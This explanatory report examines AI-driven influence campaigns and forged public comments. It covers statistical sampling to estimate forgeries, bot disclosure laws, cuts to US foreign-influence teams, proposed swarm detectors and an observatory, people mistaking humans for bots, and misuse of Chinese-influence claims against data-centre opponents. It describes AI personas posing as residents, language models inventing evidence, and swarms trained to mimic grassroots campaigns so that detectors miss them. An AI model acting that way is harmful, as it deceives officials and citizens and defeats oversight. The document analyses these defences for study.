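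Matching names and home addresses to the electoral roll is stricter, but data brokers sell those details, and the roll leaves out teenagers, many immigrants and people who have just moved. Requiring an identity document would stop most forgeries, but it would also stop comments from people who have no document or who fear their employer, an abusive former partner or the government. Schroeder and colleagues raise similar objections to "proof-of-human" systems for social media, and add that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, with periodic rechecks to curb hijacking. A consultation website could similarly check that each commenter is a resident who hasn't already commented, without recording their identity. People could still sell or lend their credentials, but an operator would have to find a willing resident for every comment.

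An agency can also measure forgery after the comments arrive. Suppose it receives 20,000 comments, chooses senders at random and reaches 200 of them, and 60 deny having written. The best estimate is that 30% of all the comments, or about 6,000, were falsely attributed. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 percentage points. Roughly doubling it gives a margin of about 6 points, so the true share probably lies between 24% and 36%. The margin depends on how many people the agency reaches and hardly at all on how many commented, so 200 answers would give about the same margin for 20 million comments.

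All this assumes that everyone the agency chose has answered. If it had to write to 1,000 senders to hear from 200, the malattributed share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if all 800 who didn't answer wrote their comments, to 86%, if none of them did. Writing to 10,000 people and hearing from 2,000 would cut the margin of error to 2 points but would not narrow this range.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 comments are malattributed. If 40% of the people whose names were misused are annoyed enough to reply, but only 15% of the genuine senders do, the agency will get 120 denials and 105 confirmations and estimate that 53% of the comments are malattributed. If the forger invented the 300 people and gave dead addresses, nobody will deny anything and the estimate will be zero. Southern California's air district, with five replies from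 about 175 people, couldn't tell which of these situations it was in.

The agency can solve much of this problem by randomly choosing 100 of the 800 senders who didn't reply, then phoning, writing to or visiting them until it has established the facts about nearly all of them. If 50 of the 100 turn out not to have written, it can estimate that about 400 of the 800 didn't either. Adding the original 60 gives 460 out of 1,000, or 46%. This takes days of staff time, but passing or rejecting a major rule on false information would be much worse.

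The agency needs to sample each side separately. Suppose 12,000 comments oppose a rule and 8,000 support it, and the agency reaches 200 senders on each side. If 30% of the opponents and 5% of the supporters say they didn't write the comments, the corrected totals are 8,400 against and 7,600 for. The margin of error on that lead of 800 is also about 800, so the two sides could be equal. If the agency had checked only the opponents, it couldn't have answered the complaint, which critics raised in Washington State, that the other side cheated too.

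A sample doesn't identify the forgeries outside it, so the agency can't delete them. But the agency can publish the estimated number of forgeries beside the tally, which would make it harder for officials to justify a decision by citing a purchased majority.

Counting arguments instead of messages makes repetition pointless. If 8,000 emails say that heaters cost too much to install, the agency records one argument about cost and checks the price. A language model can still invent evidence and give staff more to read. The approach also favours people who can hire a lawyer or an engineer to write for them. A pensioner who writes only "I can't afford this" adds nothing new after the first such letter. The number of people who can't afford it is still important, but the agency needs a survey to find it.

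A random-sample poll measures opinion directly, and Butler and Nickerson's experiment suggests that legislators may use the results if they receive them. But many people have no opinion on a capacity auction until a pollster asks. Citizens' panels address this by inviting randomly chosen residents to hear evidence and discuss it for several days. A panel of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points even if everyone invited attends, so it is better at showing what informed people find persuasive than at measuring a close division. Its members also learn things that voters haven't, and may come to disagree with those voters. Both methods take time and money, so they are hard to use on every bill.

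### Disclosure laws and closed federal teams

California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with people in the state if the operator intends to mislead them about its artificial identity so as to deceive them about the content and thereby sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, made without a person.

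These conditions exclude many campaigns to mislead officials. A bot that poses as an angry resident to sway an air district's board isn't trying to influence an election. Fake accounts that people run by hand aren't bots, and neither, arguably, is an AI persona if a person approves each post. The law doesn't require platforms to look for bots, and a state prosecutor can do little about an operator in St Petersburg. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires their providers to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, but it doesn't cover covert political personas.

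A law against all undisclosed automation would cover satire, art projects and people who schedule their own posts, and American courts strongly protect anonymous political speech. A narrower law against forging comments from named people would raise far fewer of these problems, because nobody has a right to sign a petition in someone else's name.

The US government cut back its efforts to counter foreign influence in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to free resources for other priorities and end what she described as a risk of "weaponization". In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign information manipulation and accused it of working to censor Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence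 Center, which she considered redundant.

Democrats in Congress and former officials objected that the closures would leave the country with less warning of foreign campaigns. The concern about censorship had some basis, since officials had pressed platforms to remove Americans' posts about Covid-19. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over such contacts because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a close enough link between officials' requests and what happened to their own posts. It didn't rule on whether the contacts had been lawful. But a team can identify foreign operators and publish the evidence without asking platforms to remove anything. Congress still wants that kind of work. In June 2026, 16 months after Bondi's order, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI to brief it on alleged foreign propaganda against data centres.

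### An observatory for AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues propose filling such gaps with an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, nonprofits and international bodies. It would agree on standards of evidence, give approved researchers access to data, and publish verified reports on incidents. Regulators could act on the reports, but the observatory would impose no penalties.

Independence from any one government would help the observatory, because domestic politicians run many of these campaigns and, as the paper acknowledges, may not want to restrict them. The observatory would still need data from platforms, including data on real people whose behaviour looks suspicious. The paper calls for narrowly defined inputs that preserve privacy, but it is unclear how narrow they can be, since linking accounts to one operator often requires login and device records, which are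 among the most sensitive data a platform holds.

The paper's first proposed defence is continuous detection on platforms, with public audits. Detectors would look for improbable coordination and ignore the content of posts, so nobody would have to decide what is true. That answers one free-speech objection, but detectors could still flag legitimate campaigns, because a union drive or a sudden local protest also produces bursts of similar posts. The paper concedes that it is difficult to tell swarms from genuine grassroots campaigns and that attackers could train swarms to imitate them. The better the imitation, the more genuine campaigns a detector will have to flag to catch the swarms.

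Some of the other proposals would increase the harm from such mistakes. One would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for suspected coordination, and to have a process for dealing with false positives. A teacher who organises parents against a school closure could be publicly labelled a suspected fake, and the closure vote might be over before anyone corrects the error. The paper also suggests removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets, which would affect all their users. It warns that governments could use badly designed mandates to punish platforms selectively.

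Optional "AI shields" would be a gentler measure, letting each user label, hide or rank lower any posts that a detector scores as likely to come from a swarm. The scoring would happen on the user's device to protect privacy. Users' feedback would go into a shared warning system, but the paper notes that a swarm could abuse it by reporting its opponents. The paper's strongest caution is about government-backed AI agents that post labelled counterarguments, since a government could use them to drown out its critics.

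The paper's most practical idea may be for platforms to make fake engagement worthless by discounting it when they rank posts and share advertising revenue. If the software wrongly ignores a real user's like, that user loses far less than one whose account is removed. Outsiders could test the approach by buying likes, as the Riga team did, and checking whether the post spreads further.

The paper reports no trial of any of these measures against a swarm, and none of them would stop a forged letter to a legislator. It recommends testing detectors on simulated swarms, which could reveal technical weaknesses but would have the same problems as other work with simulated people.

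### Real people mistaken for bots

Once the public has been warned that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, and some then saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation. These false claims raised support for the politician across party lines, compared with no response. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, though video may be easier to dismiss now because the experiments predate today's AI video. An official who calls 5,000 genuine letters fake may gain a similar advantage, since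 letters are also written evidence, but the experiments covered only scandals and nobody seems to have tested this.

People can sincerely mistake a human account for a bot. In *Disagree? You must be a bot!* (2021), Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge 24 Twitter accounts. Participants who knew Twitter well rated accounts that disagreed with them as more bot-like. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2021), Yan and colleagues ran a similar test with 656 people. Republicans were more likely to take conservative bots for humans, and Democrats were more likely to take conservative humans for bots. An aide who screens out suspicious messages by eye may therefore discard more from the other party's supporters.

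Elmas used Botometer's records to study which accounts people suspect outside experiments. The records contain about 251 million queries from September 2020 to June 2023, nearly all from software checking accounts in bulk. Filtering those out left about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts, made by people who apparently wanted to know about a particular account.

Most of the suspicions of Botometer's users look doubtful. On the tool's scale from 0 to 1, only 16.5% of the accounts they checked had a clearly bot-like score of 0.8 or more, while 31.5% had a clearly human-like score of 0.2 or less. The rest fell in between. Users mostly checked established accounts, with a median age of almost four years, compared with two for Twitter accounts in general. They checked a disproportionate number of political accounts but rarely checked fans of Korean pop music, who often post a lot of repetitive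 material. Elmas suggests that people may react more to what an account advocates than to how automated it looks, though English-speaking users may not have come across many K-pop fans.

Suspicion was more accurate when several people shared it. There were 801 accounts that at least five people checked on the same day. Their median bot score was 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all checked accounts, and by August 2026 Twitter or X had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Even in this group, only 28.3% scored as clearly bot-like. The largest group, 217 people, checked Elon Musk's account on one day during his legal dispute with Twitter over bots.

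Botometer's errors make all of these scores uncertain. Checking an account also isn't the same as accusing its owner, and may be the responsible thing to do before making an accusation. But Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, whom Elmas also cites, analysed public replies and found that people increasingly use "bot" to discredit and dehumanise others in political arguments.

### The data-centre campaign as a weapon against opponents

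Businesspeople and officials used claims of Chinese influence to discredit real opponents of data centres. The most specific accusations came before OpenAI's report of 10 June 2026, so the report can't have prompted them.

In May Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, was promoting Stratos, a data centre planned for up to 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, Utah. According to Fortune (2026), he claimed after the county approved it that more than 90% of the protesters had been paid and bussed in, but the Salt Lake Tribune's reporting disputes this. He blamed actors close to the Chinese Communist Party for comments on his social media accounts that he said were written by bots. He also called two Utah organisations, Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, "cells" working for China.

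Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, checked the Alliance's tax documents. According to an Alliance employee, O'Leary had claimed that it was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but its revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, in line with the past decade. On 25 June, O'Leary posted that he had no evidence that either group received Chinese funding. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money*, reports that the groups and their founders then sued him and Fox News, which had broadcast some of the claims, for defamation, alleging lost income and threats to their safety. O'Leary's lawyer called the lawsuit a "cash grab", and Fox pointed out that it had corrected the record.

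Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, also made his accusation in May, when he told an audience that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was foreign "dark money". Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists some of the posts from foreign accounts that industry groups offered as evidence in early June. One, from an account in Africa, described homes in Georgia that had lost water pressure near a Meta data centre, a problem the New York Times had also reported. Two Facebook pages, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life", were more suspicious, since both were based in Bangladesh. But the groups admitted they couldn't say how many posts came from China or its proxies, and a location in Bangladesh isn't evidence of Chinese control.

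Officials who responded on the day of OpenAI's report were more careful. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, cited OpenAI's findings in a statement but accepted that there were "legitimate questions about data centers" (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Senator Cotton's office sent a letter seeking a federal investigation into foreign influence, but granted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes on AI data centers*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) still expected the report to fuel further claims of foreign meddling. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI had tried to prevent this by telling reporters that the debate already existed and that there was no sign the operation had succeeded.

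Only about 200 of the suspected Chinese accounts that X disclosed in August had posted about AI and energy, but Deseret News (2026) quotes Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, as saying that the number was "probably 200,000". In the same interview, Stewart warned developers not to tell communities that China had duped them, because some of the communities' concerns were real.

Accurate findings can also mislead when analysts group them badly. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) examined an analysis by Alethea, a threat intelligence company, that the New York Times had featured, and found that nearly every example of foreign influence in it was a translation, repost or reworking of American journalism and research. Alethea replied that it hadn't attempted to measure impact, but it had warned in the analysis that such activity could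 lead to stalled permits and projects too toxic to finish. The House committee made a similar leap in its June letter. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that the committee cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That estimate covers opposition campaigns in general and doesn't isolate the part due to foreign propaganda.

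Anyone who wanted to check public opinion could look at polls. Walker cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the spring. In Utah, a Deseret News poll found 60% against the Box Elder project and 26% in favour. Stuart Adams, the state senate president who had championed the project, lost his primary in June, as did two of the county commissioners who had voted for it.
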